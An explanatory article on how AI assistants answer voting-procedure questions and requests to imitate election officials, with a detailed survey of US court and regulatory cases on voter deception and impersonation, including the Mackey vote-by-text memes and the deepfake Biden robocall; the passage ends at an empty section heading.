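# How AI Assistants Should Handle Requests to Imitate Officials and Questions About Voting Procedure

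## The two kinds of request and the ways to respond

People make two kinds of request to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that can prevent someone from voting. One is a question about voting procedure, such as "When is the last day to register in Michigan?" The other is a request to write in an official's name, such as "Write a message from our Secretary of State telling voters their polling place has moved." In most states the secretary of state is the chief election official, so voters would have good reason to believe such a message.

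The Michigan question is about voting logistics, meaning the facts a person needs to vote: eligibility, registration, deadlines, places, hours, identification and methods of voting. Whoever asks it almost certainly wants the truth. The danger is that the assistant gives the wrong date by mistake, and the person believes it and misses the deadline.

The message from the Secretary of State is an imitation, meaning text, sound or images in the name, voice or likeness of a real person or office, whether or not it fools anyone. The assistant may do exactly what the user wants and still cause harm, because the user may send the message to thousands of people whose polling place has not moved. That would be impersonation, which means presenting an imitation as genuine to people who are meant to believe it. It would also be voter deception, that is, knowingly telling people something false about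 voting logistics so that they fail to vote or their vote does not count. But an election office that had to move a polling place because a pipe burst in the school gym could make the same request in the same words.

Better information protects the Michigan voter from an honest mistake, but it does not stop a user who knows where the polling place is and wants to send other people to the wrong place.

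### How many people ask

Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, a minority of Americans said they were turning to AI for help with voting. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 10% to help decide whom to vote for. Labow's description of this as "few" adults is fair as a share of the electorate, though 12% of American adults is more than 30 million people.

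Other surveys used different questions and got different figures. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey, 2 in 5 Americans said they had used AI to look up election information (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation). That wording is broad, and some respondents may have counted the AI summaries that appear above search results. In a May poll by Change Research, 15% of respondents thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

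Survey questions about chatbots also miss people who come across AI without looking for it. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works with state officials, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results. AP-NORC (2026) found that 11% of adults used chatbots daily, up from 6% in 2024, although about half of adults had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search was reliable.

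### Who sets the rules, and how late they change

Congress sets the date of federal elections, but the states run them. Secretaries of state and other chief election officials work with county and municipal clerks to set procedures, keep the registration lists, administer mail voting and certify the results. As a result, registration deadlines and mail-ballot rules differ by state, and polling places differ by precinct. A correct answer to the Michigan question must therefore fit the state, the year and the particular election, and it may also depend on how the person plans to register.

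Voting rules also change, sometimes within months of a vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes several changes that led AI models to make errors in June 2026. Early that year, Arizona moved its primary from August 4 to July 21. It had also temporarily changed how long voters have to "cure" a mail ballot by confirming that a signature is theirs when officials cannot match it. For federal elections, the period went from five business days after Election Day to five calendar days in 2026, which moved the November deadline from Tuesday the 10th to Sunday the 8th. Courts can also change the rules. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 ruling established that officials cannot reject an otherwise valid mail ballot only because the voter left the date off the outer envelope or got it wrong.

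An even larger change nearly came in the summer. On June 29, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to reject a Republican challenge to a Mississippi law on ballots that arrive after Election Day, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says states can count mail ballots* (2026). If one justice had voted the other way, 14 states would have had about four months to rework their rules and tell voters, according to *What the Watson v. Republican National Committee Decision Means* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute. Maryland had already passed a law to keep counting late-arriving votes for state and local offices even if the Court barred them for federal ones, so the same ballot could have been on time for governor and too late for Congress.

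Small differences in the wording of a ballot deadline matter a lot. A "postmarked by" deadline applies to the date the post office stamps on the envelope, while a "received by" deadline applies to the day the ballot reaches the election office. According to Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Receipt Deadlines*, as of July 2026 five states required mail ballots to arrive before Election Day, 31 required them by Election Day, and 14 states and the District of Columbia accepted them afterward if they were postmarked in time. The extra time ran from one day in Texas to 21 days in Washington.

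Suppose a voter mailed a ballot on Tuesday, November 3, and it was postmarked that day and arrived on Thursday. It would have been on time in Mississippi, which had a five-day window, but a day late in Texas and at least two days late in the 36 states that required arrival on or before Election Day. If an assistant had told a voter in one of those 36 states that the ballot only had to be postmarked by Election Day, the voter could have followed the instructions and still not had the ballot counted. The opposite mistake usually does less damage, since a voter who wrongly believes the ballot must arrive by Tuesday will tend to mail it early. On the last day, though, that voter might decide it is too late and not vote.

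Even the correct phrase can mislead voters, because the Postal Service does not guarantee a postmark on the day a voter drops off a ballot. VoteAmerica's *Absentee and mail ballot deadlines* therefore recommends mailing it at least a week before the deadline. Election offices can also be unclear about this requirement. In May 2026, the Harford County Board of Elections (2026) in Maryland had to clarify an earlier message that told voters to return replacement ballots by 8 p.m. on Election Day "by mail, drop box, or at any polling place." The board explained that mailed ballots had to be postmarked by Election Day.

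### Why language models get this wrong

A model's training text ends at a cutoff date, so it doesn't include any deadline change a legislature makes after that. A model can also give an outdated rule when the change came before the cutoff, probably because far more pages describe the old rule than the recent amendment. Since 2024, Minnesota has let any US citizen aged 18 or over witness an absentee ballot. Two years later, de la Fuente and colleagues found that models frequently still gave the old rule, which required a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

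A predictive model also fills gaps with whatever is typical. Many states close registration some time before an election, so a model that lacks one state's rule can easily produce a typical deadline. Burke (2024), in *'The chatbots are not ready for primetime'*, reported for the Associated Press that in early 2024 four of five chatbots wrongly said people in Nevada could not register in the weeks before Election Day. Such guesses are worded as confidently as correct answers, so readers can't tell them apart. De la Fuente and colleagues use the term "false certainty" for this pattern of definite answers to questions where the rule was conditional or had recently changed.

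The wording of a question also affects the answer. Utah asks mail voters for four identification digits, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. When they asked three other questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot without them could still count.

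Most assistants can now search the web, so they can give grounded answers, which draw on sources fetched at the time of the question rather than on what the model learned in training. Grounding helps a good deal. De la Fuente and colleagues judged only about a third of the answers that cited no source to be complete. But an assistant that searches can repeat errors from the pages it finds. ChatGPT gave Schaul and Duncan the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, citing a small voter-guide site with much AI-generated content, whose owner told them, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." Official information can also be hard to find, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue researchers suspect is why five of the six models in their study gave Arizona's old signature deadline even with web search available.

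Search also happens at intervals. In States United Democracy Center's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), Luis Lozada, head of the election-data nonprofit Democracy Works, calls this a structural problem, not a one-time bug, and gives the example of a candidate who filed three days ago.

### Where people set an assistant's behavior

Training is the first of four layers at which people can set an assistant's behavior. Developers use it to give a model general habits, such as admitting that a rule may have changed or declining to write a fake official notice. OpenAI publishes the behavior it wants in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a Model Spec principle that ChatGPT should not manipulate users or hide relevant facts from them. For the reasons above, training is a poor way to give a model this year's deadlines.

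System instructions are text that a company places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. An operator (a business, campaign or agency that builds a product on a model) can write its own. A county could tell the assistant on its website to answer only from the county's pages. A campaign could tell its assistant to write in the candidate's voice, which would make every reply an imitation, though one the candidate had approved.

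Product features are the systems a company builds around the model. By October 20, 2026, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT in the United States to data from Democracy Works, which works with state and local officials to compile registration rules, deadlines and voting locations, and monitors them for changes. ChatGPT's answers also linked to official sources. Companies can also use product features to limit what an assistant provides. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after Schaul and Duncan told the company about errors. In February 2026, Google's AI search began replacing written answers to many election questions with lists of links, and States United found that none of these lists identified the state's official election site as the place to go.

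Usage rules apply to people, not to the model. OpenAI forbids using its tools to interfere with elections, discourage people from voting, or deceive others about where AI-generated content came from. It can restrict or close the accounts of users who break these rules. The rules matter most for conduct that no single request reveals, such as sending a harmless-looking draft to voters as if it were official.

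As de la Fuente and colleagues caution about their own tests, the interface a developer offers to other programmers does not necessarily include the system instructions, filters and election safeguards of the developer's own app. An operator who builds on a model should not assume that it comes with the consumer product's election features, and anyone judging an assistant should test the product that voters use.

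### Answering, redirecting, refusing and marking

Answering means giving the fact itself, such as the date, the address, or the list of accepted identification. A correct and complete answer, ideally one grounded in a source, is the most direct protection against an honest mistake, and it saves the voter a further search.

Redirection means sending the user to an authoritative source, either instead of answering or along with an answer. An authoritative source is the office that sets or administers the rule, or a data service compiled with such offices. States United argues for state election sites because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first. Redirection gives voters a way to catch honest mistakes, but only if they follow the link. Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told Schaul and Duncan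 that people should verify with official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going."

Refusal means declining all or part of a request, with or without offering something else. It is mainly useful against deliberate deception, such as a request for a false notice about a polling place. But it also denies help to honest users, such as the election office with the burst pipe, whenever the assistant cannot tell them from dishonest ones. An assistant can also refuse the Michigan question. That avoids giving a wrong date, but a person who wanted to register gets no help unless the assistant links to the state's election site.

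Provenance marking means attaching a visible label, a hidden watermark or signed metadata to content to show that AI made or altered it. It is meant to limit deception after the content leaves the assistant, when someone sees a picture or hears a voice and wonders whether it is real. A mark shows where content came from but not whether it is true. AI-labeled content could be a post with the wrong registration deadline or an election office's accurate notice that a polling place has moved.

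## Lies about when, where and how to vote: what courts have punished

American law protects much false speech, including most political lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won the Congressional Medal of Honor, even though such claims are easy to check. According to the lead opinion, some false statements are inevitable if people are to express their views openly and vigorously. People who lie about a candidate's plans are rarely taken to court unless the lie is defamatory.

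Voter deception may be different. *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) concerned a Minnesota ban on political badges, buttons and other insignia inside polling places. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that a state "may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." The remark is dictum, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case. Lower courts take the Supreme Court's dicta seriously, but they disagree about how far this remark goes.

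Congress has never passed a law specifically against deceiving voters. The House approved a bill in 2007 and the Senate received another in 2021, as Jurecic notes in *Does a Civil Rights Law Prohibit Lies About Voting?* (2024), but neither became law. Federal prosecutors, regulators and voters have therefore used laws written to address other wrongs, such as conspiracies, threats and misleading phone calls. Their success has depended heavily on how well a particular lie fits one of those laws.

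### The vote-by-text memes

On November 1, 2016, a week before the presidential election, Douglass Mackey posted an image on Twitter inviting Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by texting "Hillary" to the number 59925, which was not a real way to vote. The image had the Clinton campaign's logo and a photo of a Black woman holding a sign in support of Clinton. Shortly after midnight he posted a similar image in Spanish, and on November 2 he reposted a third from another user. Mackey wrote under the name "Ricky Vaughn" and had gained 51,000 followers, mostly with posts that supported Donald Trump or attacked Clinton.

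The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit gives the fullest account of the case in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). Twitter at first decided that the post broke none of its rules, then suspended the account after news organizations reported on it. About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number. About 98% of them received an automatic warning that the ad had nothing to do with the Clinton campaign, because the campaign had noticed similar images and contacted its text-message supplier on October 29. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

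In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Mackey under Section 241 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone in the exercise of a federal right. The statute dates from 1870, when Congress was trying to stop white Southerners from using terror to keep Black Americans from voting. According to Jurecic, the Justice Department had apparently never used it against false information about an election. The jurors told the judge they could not agree on a verdict, deliberated further, and found Mackey guilty on March 31, 2023. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

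On July 9, 2025, the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal because prosecutors had not proved that Mackey knowingly agreed with anyone to commit the offense. Both sides accepted that he had posted the images, and that posting them on his own would not violate Section 241, even if he wanted to cheat people of their votes.

Their evidence came mostly from private Twitter groups in which Trump supporters planned what to post. In late September, a member of one group shared a fake ad suggesting people could vote over social media in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, and asked whether the group could make a similar one for Clinton. Mackey belonged to that group but left around October 5, before its members seriously pursued the idea. He was still in another group, the War Room, when members posted two vote-by-tweet or vote-by-text images on October 29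 and ten related messages the next day.

Some of those messages are hard to read as satire. Members worried that Trump supporters might believe the images and stay home. One suggested making the trick more believable by complaining that only Clinton's supporters could vote by text. A member who had pleaded guilty to violating Section 241 testified under the pseudonym "Microchip" that he had hoped Clinton voters would see his posts and vote incorrectly.

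But prosecutors could not show that Mackey had seen any of this. The War Room received more than 600 messages a day. The twelve relevant ones appeared in two short bursts, and Mackey had posted nothing there for two weeks. He testified that he had muted the group and had found the images on 4chan, a public message board. The government did not dispute that he had downloaded the first two from 4chan. The user whose image he reposted joined the War Room only later. Microchip described "kind of like a silent agreement" among members, but did not claim to have ever met or spoken to Mackey.

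The judges compared the case with a 1960 decision about suspected Mafia members who met in Apalachin, New York, and then lied to investigators about why they were there. The men might have agreed to lie, but each could just as easily have decided on his own that lying was wiser. Similarly, Mackey might have joined the War Room's plan, or found the images and posted them independently. Prosecutors had to give the jury a reason to choose between those accounts, and the court found that they had not.

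The court assumed, without deciding, that Section 241 covers lies of this kind, and reversed because the evidence did not show that Mackey had joined an agreement to injure people's right to vote. It acknowledged evidence that other War Room members had made such an agreement, and that Mackey may have wanted the same thing. It did not find that the posts were a harmless joke, which is roughly how Mackey described them. So it would be wrong to cite *Mackey* as a ruling either that people have a right to post false voting instructions or that Section 241 forbids them.

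### Can a lie "injure" the right to vote?

Mackey's lawyer, Yaakov Roth, argued that Section 241 covers only coercion, such as Ku Klux Klan members standing outside the polls. He said that if a lie could "injure" the right to vote, prosecutors could also charge people for lying about a candidate's background, endorsements or policies. Roth also argued that Mackey had no fair warning, because nobody had faced such a charge before.

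Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, made a similar argument in a brief to the court. He warned that the government's reading would turn Section 241 into a ban on any speech that officials later judged harmful to constitutional rights. But his objection was to the statute's vagueness, and he suggested that the First Amendment would probably allow narrow, clear laws against knowing falsehoods about the time, place or mechanics of an election. Even Mackey conceded in his brief that his argument did not necessarily rule out such a law.

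Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar at UCLA, filed a brief supporting the government, as did the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. At the oral argument that Jurecic reported, government lawyer Erik Paulsen tried to distinguish voter deception from ordinary political lying. A lie about a candidate may change how people vote, but they still cast a vote that officials count. A person who texts "Hillary" to a phone number believes they have voted when they have not.

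The judges tested both positions. Reena Raggi asked about a volunteer who tells a voter to write their choice on a slip of paper and then throws the paper away. Roth did not think this would clearly violate Section 241, and he said the same of a fake website that pretended to accept votes. His reading would leave a good deal of cheating outside the law. Raggi then asked Paulsen about supporters who stay home because of a false rumor on election morning that their candidate has died. Paulsen admitted this might be a gray area.

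Another problem with Paulsen's test is that, read literally, it would cover the fake text vote but not the simplest lie about voting, a false election date. Someone who hears that the election is on Wednesday does not believe on Tuesday that they have already voted. Paulsen also offered a broader version, under which Section 241 covers schemes meant to ensure that people's votes are not cast or not counted. That version easily covers a false date, but it also covers the rumor about the dead candidate.

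### State laws against voter deception

Some states already have laws of the kind Volokh described. The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression* makes it a felony to knowingly misinform people about when, where or how an election is held in order to keep them from voting at the right place or time. An attempt is enough for a conviction, so prosecutors do not have to find a voter who believed the false information. Another clause covers knowingly false or misleading information on any subject if it is meant to persuade someone not to vote.

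In the 60 days before an election, Minnesota law forbids sending information that the sender knows is materially false and intends to use to impede or prevent someone from voting. The law covers false information about the time, place and manner of an election, who is eligible to vote, and threats to voters' physical safety. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and anyone injured by a violation can sue.

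On August 20, 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, sided against the state in a First Amendment challenge, even though the law's knowledge and intent requirements seem to protect honest speakers well. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, wrote for the panel that the Constitution protects the speech of the group that brought the case.

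The Minnesota Voters Alliance, which also brought the case about political buttons, argues that a clause in the state constitution on restoring civil rights bars people convicted of felonies from voting until they have finished their whole sentence, including supervised release. A state statute lets them vote as soon as they leave prison. The Alliance's director had published articles on the question, and the group sued because it feared prosecution. Anoka County then counterclaimed for damages and an order to stop the Alliance from violating the law, which made the fear look reasonable.

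The state relied on the Supreme Court's footnote. In *Defendant Ellison's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the Minnesota Attorney General's lawyers called the footnote an "explicit instruction" that states may prohibit such messages, and added that the First Amendment does not protect statements meant to commit fraud. They later distinguished opinions about who should be able to vote from false statements of fact about who is eligible.

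Stras rejected each part of this. The panel read the footnote to mean only that a state can ban intentionally misleading messages about voting when the ban is otherwise consistent with the First Amendment, so such messages keep some protection. The line between fact and opinion did not help either, because whether someone won a medal is also a fact, and the Supreme Court had still protected a lie about it. Both sides in this dispute could also cite a legal text to support their view.

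The comparison with fraud failed because fraud normally requires reliance, meaning that someone believes a lie and is harmed by acting on it. A person can violate Minnesota's law even if nobody believes the lie. Stras accepted that misleading voters can do serious harm. But the Supreme Court has been unwilling to add to the historical categories of unprotected speech, such as fraud and defamation, and the panel found no long tradition of punishing false statements about voting. When a law restricts protected speech because of its content, the state must satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

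The ruling's importance for ordinary voter deception is debatable. The Alliance was arguing openly about what the state constitution means and seems to have believed what it said, so a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that it knew its statements were false. A fake notice that gives Wednesday as Election Day involves no such dispute, and a state has a much better reason to ban it. But the panel's points about reliance and tradition apply equally to the fake notice. A Minnesota prosecutor who charged its author would now have to defend the statute under a harder test than the footnote seemed to require. The ruling came on a request for a preliminary injunction, before final judgment, and does not bind courts outside the Eighth Circuit.

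### When a lie works as a threat

Voters have had more success in civil court with Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person, or attempt to, for voting or trying to vote. Unlike Section 241, it applies to someone acting alone. But a false message violates it only if the message frightens or pressures voters in some way.

In the summer of 2020, two conservative activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, used robocalls to lie about voting by mail. The recorded message warned that voting by mail would expose people to surveillance by the government and private companies. The Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023) traces the civil case that followed in New York. A civil rights organization and eight voters sued in October, arguing that voters who believed the message had to choose between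 risking Covid-19 infection at a polling place and not voting.

On October 28, six days before the election, Judge Victor Marrero ordered Wohl and Burkman to make new robocalls to everyone who had received the false ones and tell them what the court had found. Their lawyer answered that criminal charges in other states made it difficult to comply. On October 30, Marrero ruled that they had not supplied enough information to show whether they had obeyed. It is unclear how many voters heard a correction. Both men pleaded guilty in an Ohio prosecution in October 2022, and in March 2023 Marrero ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial on liability.

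In these rulings, Marrero worked out a test that other courts have since used. A message counts as intimidation if a reasonable recipient who knows the context would take it as a threat of injury, intended to deter people from voting. The injury can be physical harm, legal trouble, economic harm, surveillance or the release of personal information.

Disturbing conduct does not always meet the test. In *Fair Fight, Inc. v. Engelbrecht* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia had concerns about how activists had challenged individual voters under a Georgia law, but ruled for the activists after a trial because the plaintiffs had not proved a violation of Section 11(b). Mackey's images would probably not meet the test either, because they offered Clinton's supporters an easy way to vote and gave them nothing to fear.

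### The robocall in Joe Biden's voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting in the primary would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. The message falsely implied that people who voted in January would lose their vote in November, though it gave no false information about the date or polling place.

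Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals in the primary, wrote the script. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses emails, texts and an interview to reconstruct how he made the calls. He included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. He paid an acquaintance, a street magician, $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The message invited people to call that number if they wanted no more calls, and the former chair's phone began ringing that evening.

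Three sets of proceedings followed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, finished its case first. It applied the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly causing false caller information to appear "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value." A caller can break this law even if the content of the call is true, but the commission treated the imitation of Biden and the advice to "save" a vote as evidence of Kramer's intent.

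The Federal Communications Commission also held that the caller-ID law requires only an intent to defraud, whereas an ordinary fraud lawsuit requires proof that someone relied on the false statement. The Minnesota law also lacked a reliance requirement, which troubled the Eighth Circuit. The caller-ID law may be easier to defend, because a caller must falsify a phone number to break it, not merely express a view about an election.

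The commission fined Kramer $6 million. Investigators counted 9,581 calls and verified 3,000 of them. The commission started from $1,000 for each verified call, its usual figure for large-scale caller-ID fraud, and doubled it because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm. Kramer did not contest the proposed penalty before the commission adopted it.

Meanwhile, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) had announced indictments for felony voter suppression and for the misdemeanor of impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors combined cases from several counties into a single trial with 11 counts of each offense, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

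Kramer admitted at trial that he was behind the calls but denied that they were a crime. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reported that he testified he had wanted to warn the country about AI and called the robocall his "one good deed this year." His legal defense depended on the unusual circumstances of that year's primary. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, but the state held its primary anyway. Biden was not on the ballot, although he won with write-in votes.

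Kramer therefore argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, to which the voter-suppression law did not apply. The defense added that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. On June 13, 2025, the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Ramer inferred that the jurors "apparently agreed" with these arguments, but juries do not give reasons. They may also have accepted that he meant the call as a warning, or had a reasonable doubt.

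### The civil judgment

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the companies that carried it. They relied on Section 11(b), the federal robocall law and two New Hampshire laws on political phone calls. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, and later settled.

In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused that request in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* and explained why "save your vote" could be a threat. Using Marrero's test, the court found that the message threatened listeners with a legal consequence, namely that voting in the primary would invalidate or weaken their vote in November. It also saw a threat in the claim that voting would damage Biden's chances of reelection.

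The first of these reasons is stronger, because people who believe they will lose their November vote have something personal to fear. The claim about Biden's chances is closer to an ordinary argument about tactics. Campaigns often tell voters that some choice will help the other side, and if that alone were intimidation, Section 11(b) would cover a great deal of normal campaigning. The court did not have to separate the two, because both appeared in the same call.

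Kramer never responded to the lawsuit. In a default judgment, the court treats the facts alleged in the complaint as true and decides only whether they amount to a violation. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc concluded that they did on all four claims and recommended awarding each of the three voters $7,500 (*League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, 2025). No one objected, and District Judge McAuliffe approved the recommendation on November 20 (McAuliffe, 2025).

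Each voter was entitled to $500 under the robocall law and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, and Saint-Marc tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly and willfully. None of the money was awarded under the Voting Rights Act. All three voters had realized that the call was fake and had voted.

The court also issued a permanent nationwide injunction. It forbids Kramer to organize deceptive robocalls that intimidate voters, or to use automated election calls in which a convincingly altered recording makes people appear, without their consent, to say things they didn't say. He also may not falsify caller information on election calls or send prerecorded political messages without identifying who is behind them. The plaintiffs also asked for a general order to obey the laws he had broken, but Saint-Marc found that too vague to enforce.

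The plaintiffs had hoped for an injunction before the November 2024 election. The court denied their request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025, more than four months after the election, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group that represented them. In the Wohl and Burkman case, by contrast, the judge acted twelve days after the plaintiffs filed suit.

### Why the same call led to opposite results

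Saint-Marc explained that the acquittal did not prevent the civil judgment because the civil claims rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof. Prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, while the voters only had to show that their account was more likely true than not.

The statutes also required proof of different facts. The straw-poll argument challenged a central part of the state's voter-suppression charge, but it did not rebut a charge of falsifying a phone number. It did not matter to the FCC whether Biden was formally a candidate or whether the party recognized the primary. The state law against misrepresenting the origin of political calls covers only calls that take sides in an election or contain information about a candidate or party. This call plainly contained such information, since it discussed Republicans, Democrats and Donald Trump.

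Kramer fought the criminal charges and won, but he did not answer the FCC's proposed penalty or the civil complaint. The penalty and the judgment are therefore weaker evidence of how a court would rule if the defendant contested the case. The March 2025 ruling is stronger evidence because the companies argued their side, although the court was still assuming that the complaint's allegations were true.

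The plaintiffs may not have had the right to sue under Section 11(b). The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024) filed a brief urging the court to dismiss that claim, and other courts have split on whether private people can enforce the section or must leave it to the Attorney General. Saint-Marc assumed that they can, without deciding the point. A lawyer for the League called the judgment a "critical precedent" in comments that Insurance Journal published, which seems too strong because the defendant never appeared and the court left a basic question open.

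The penalties have also cost Kramer little so far. He told reporters after the civil judgment that he would not pay the $22,500 he owed the three voters, and he has refused to pay the $6 million as well.

### What prosecutors and plaintiffs have to prove

| Case | Message | Law | State of mind required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Mackey* | Clinton supporters can vote by text | Section 241 | Knowing agreement with someone else to injure people's right to vote | Jury convicted in 2023; Second Circuit reversed in 2025 |
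| Wohl and Burkman, New York civil case | Voting by mail exposes people to surveillance | Section 11(b) | Intent to deter voting, through a message that a reasonable recipient would take as a threat | Judge ordered corrective calls in 2020 and ruled for the plaintiffs in 2023 |
| Kramer, FCC | Biden's voice and another person's phone number | Truth in Caller ID Act | Knowing use of false caller information, with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully gain | $6 million penalty in 2024 |
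| Kramer, criminal trial | "Save your vote" for November | New Hampshire laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | For voter suppression, a knowing attempt to deter voting by deceptive means | Jury acquitted on 22 counts in 2025 |
| Kramer, civil case | The same call | Section 11(b), federal robocall law and two state laws | For Section 11(b), as in the New York case; for triple damages, a knowing or willful violation | Default judgment in 2025: $7,500 for each of three voters, and an injunction |
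| *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* | People on supervised release cannot vote (a disputed legal claim) | Minnesota's law on false election information | Knowledge that the information is materially false, and intent to keep someone from voting | Eighth Circuit held in 2026 that the First Amendment protects the speech |

The state laws against voter deception require that the speaker know the information is false or misleading and use it to try to keep someone from voting. They do not cover a person who passes on the wrong registration deadline in good faith. The speaker usually does not have to succeed. Kramer owes damages to three people who were not fooled by the call, and New Hampshire's statute punishes the attempt.

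Each of the federal laws requires more than a lie. Section 241 requires an agreement between at least two people, Section 11(b) requires intimidation, and the caller-ID law requires false caller information. Someone acting alone who posts a false election date on social media, without threatening anyone, probably breaks none of the three. Whether that person has committed a crime depends mostly on state law and, within the Eighth Circuit, also on whether that law survives strict scrutiny.

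## Posing as an official or candidate: where the law draws the line

In *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court protected a lie that a man told about himself. In 2007, at his first public meeting as a board member of a California water district, Xavier Alvarez falsely introduced himself as a retired Marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The government defended the law he had broken by pointing to other laws that punish lying, including the one against posing as a federal officer. It argued that if those laws were constitutional, a ban on lying about medals should be too.

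Justice Anthony Kennedy rejected the comparison in the lead opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He wrote that laws against impersonating an officer or falsely speaking for the government "protect the integrity of Government processes, quite apart from merely restricting false speech." Alvarez's boast might have won him some respect, but it gave him no power over anyone. People obey an officer because of the office, so an impostor is using power that belongs to the government.

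Only three other justices joined Kennedy's opinion. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed that the medal law was invalid, but they distinguished it from impersonation laws in a different way. Breyer wrote that laws against impersonating officials typically cover acts, "not mere speech," and may require proof that the pretense deceived someone into doing something they would not otherwise have done. The three dissenters would have upheld even the medal law. None of the nine justices suggested that bans on posing as an officer might be struck down.

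Congress passed a narrower medal law a year later. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*, it covers only fraudulent claims that people make to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

### Posing as the government under federal law

The main federal impersonation crime is in section 912 of Title 18 of the US Code and carries a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant falsely pretended to be an officer or employee acting under the authority of the United States, and either acted in that role or used it to demand or obtain something of value. A man who tells people in a bar that he works for the FBI has probably not committed this crime unless he goes on to do something like question a witness as an FBI agent.

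A person can break the federal impersonation law without seeking money. In *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943), the defendants had posed as FBI agents to find out where someone was. The statute then required an "intent to defraud," and the Supreme Court held that it was enough to deceive a person into a course of action they would not otherwise have taken. Congress has since removed "intent to defraud" from the statute, and courts have disagreed about whether prosecutors must still prove it.

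A written imitation can also count as criminal impersonation. In *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel* (2014), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a tax preparer who had forged a letter from a congressman's office and rejected a First Amendment argument based on *Alvarez*.

Section 912 covers only federal offices, and states and counties run American elections. It therefore doesn't cover a fake message about a polling place from Michigan's Secretary of State or a county clerk. A fake Postal Service notice about mail ballots would fit the statute better. Section 912 also doesn't cover candidates as such. An imitation of a sitting president asking for votes is a harder case, because the president holds a federal office but asking for votes is not an exercise of official authority.

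The Federal Trade Commission's rule on impersonating governments and businesses, in force since April 2024, has nearly the opposite gap. It covers federal, state and local governments, and forbids posing as an agency or its officers or falsely claiming a connection with one. But it applies only to conduct in or affecting commerce, and the false claim must be likely to affect what someone does about goods or services. The commission could probably act against a fake county office that charged people $30 to "update" their voter registration, but the rule would not apply if the office sent them to the wrong polling place for free.

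State law has to cover the cases that fall between the two. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many states have drawn on, makes it a misdemeanor to pretend to hold a public position in order to make someone submit to that authority or otherwise act on the pretense to their own harm. That definition fits the polling-place message well. Some states also protect candidates from impersonation. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Steve Kramer under such a law over the Biden robocall but did not win a conviction.

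### The calls from "Elections Canada"

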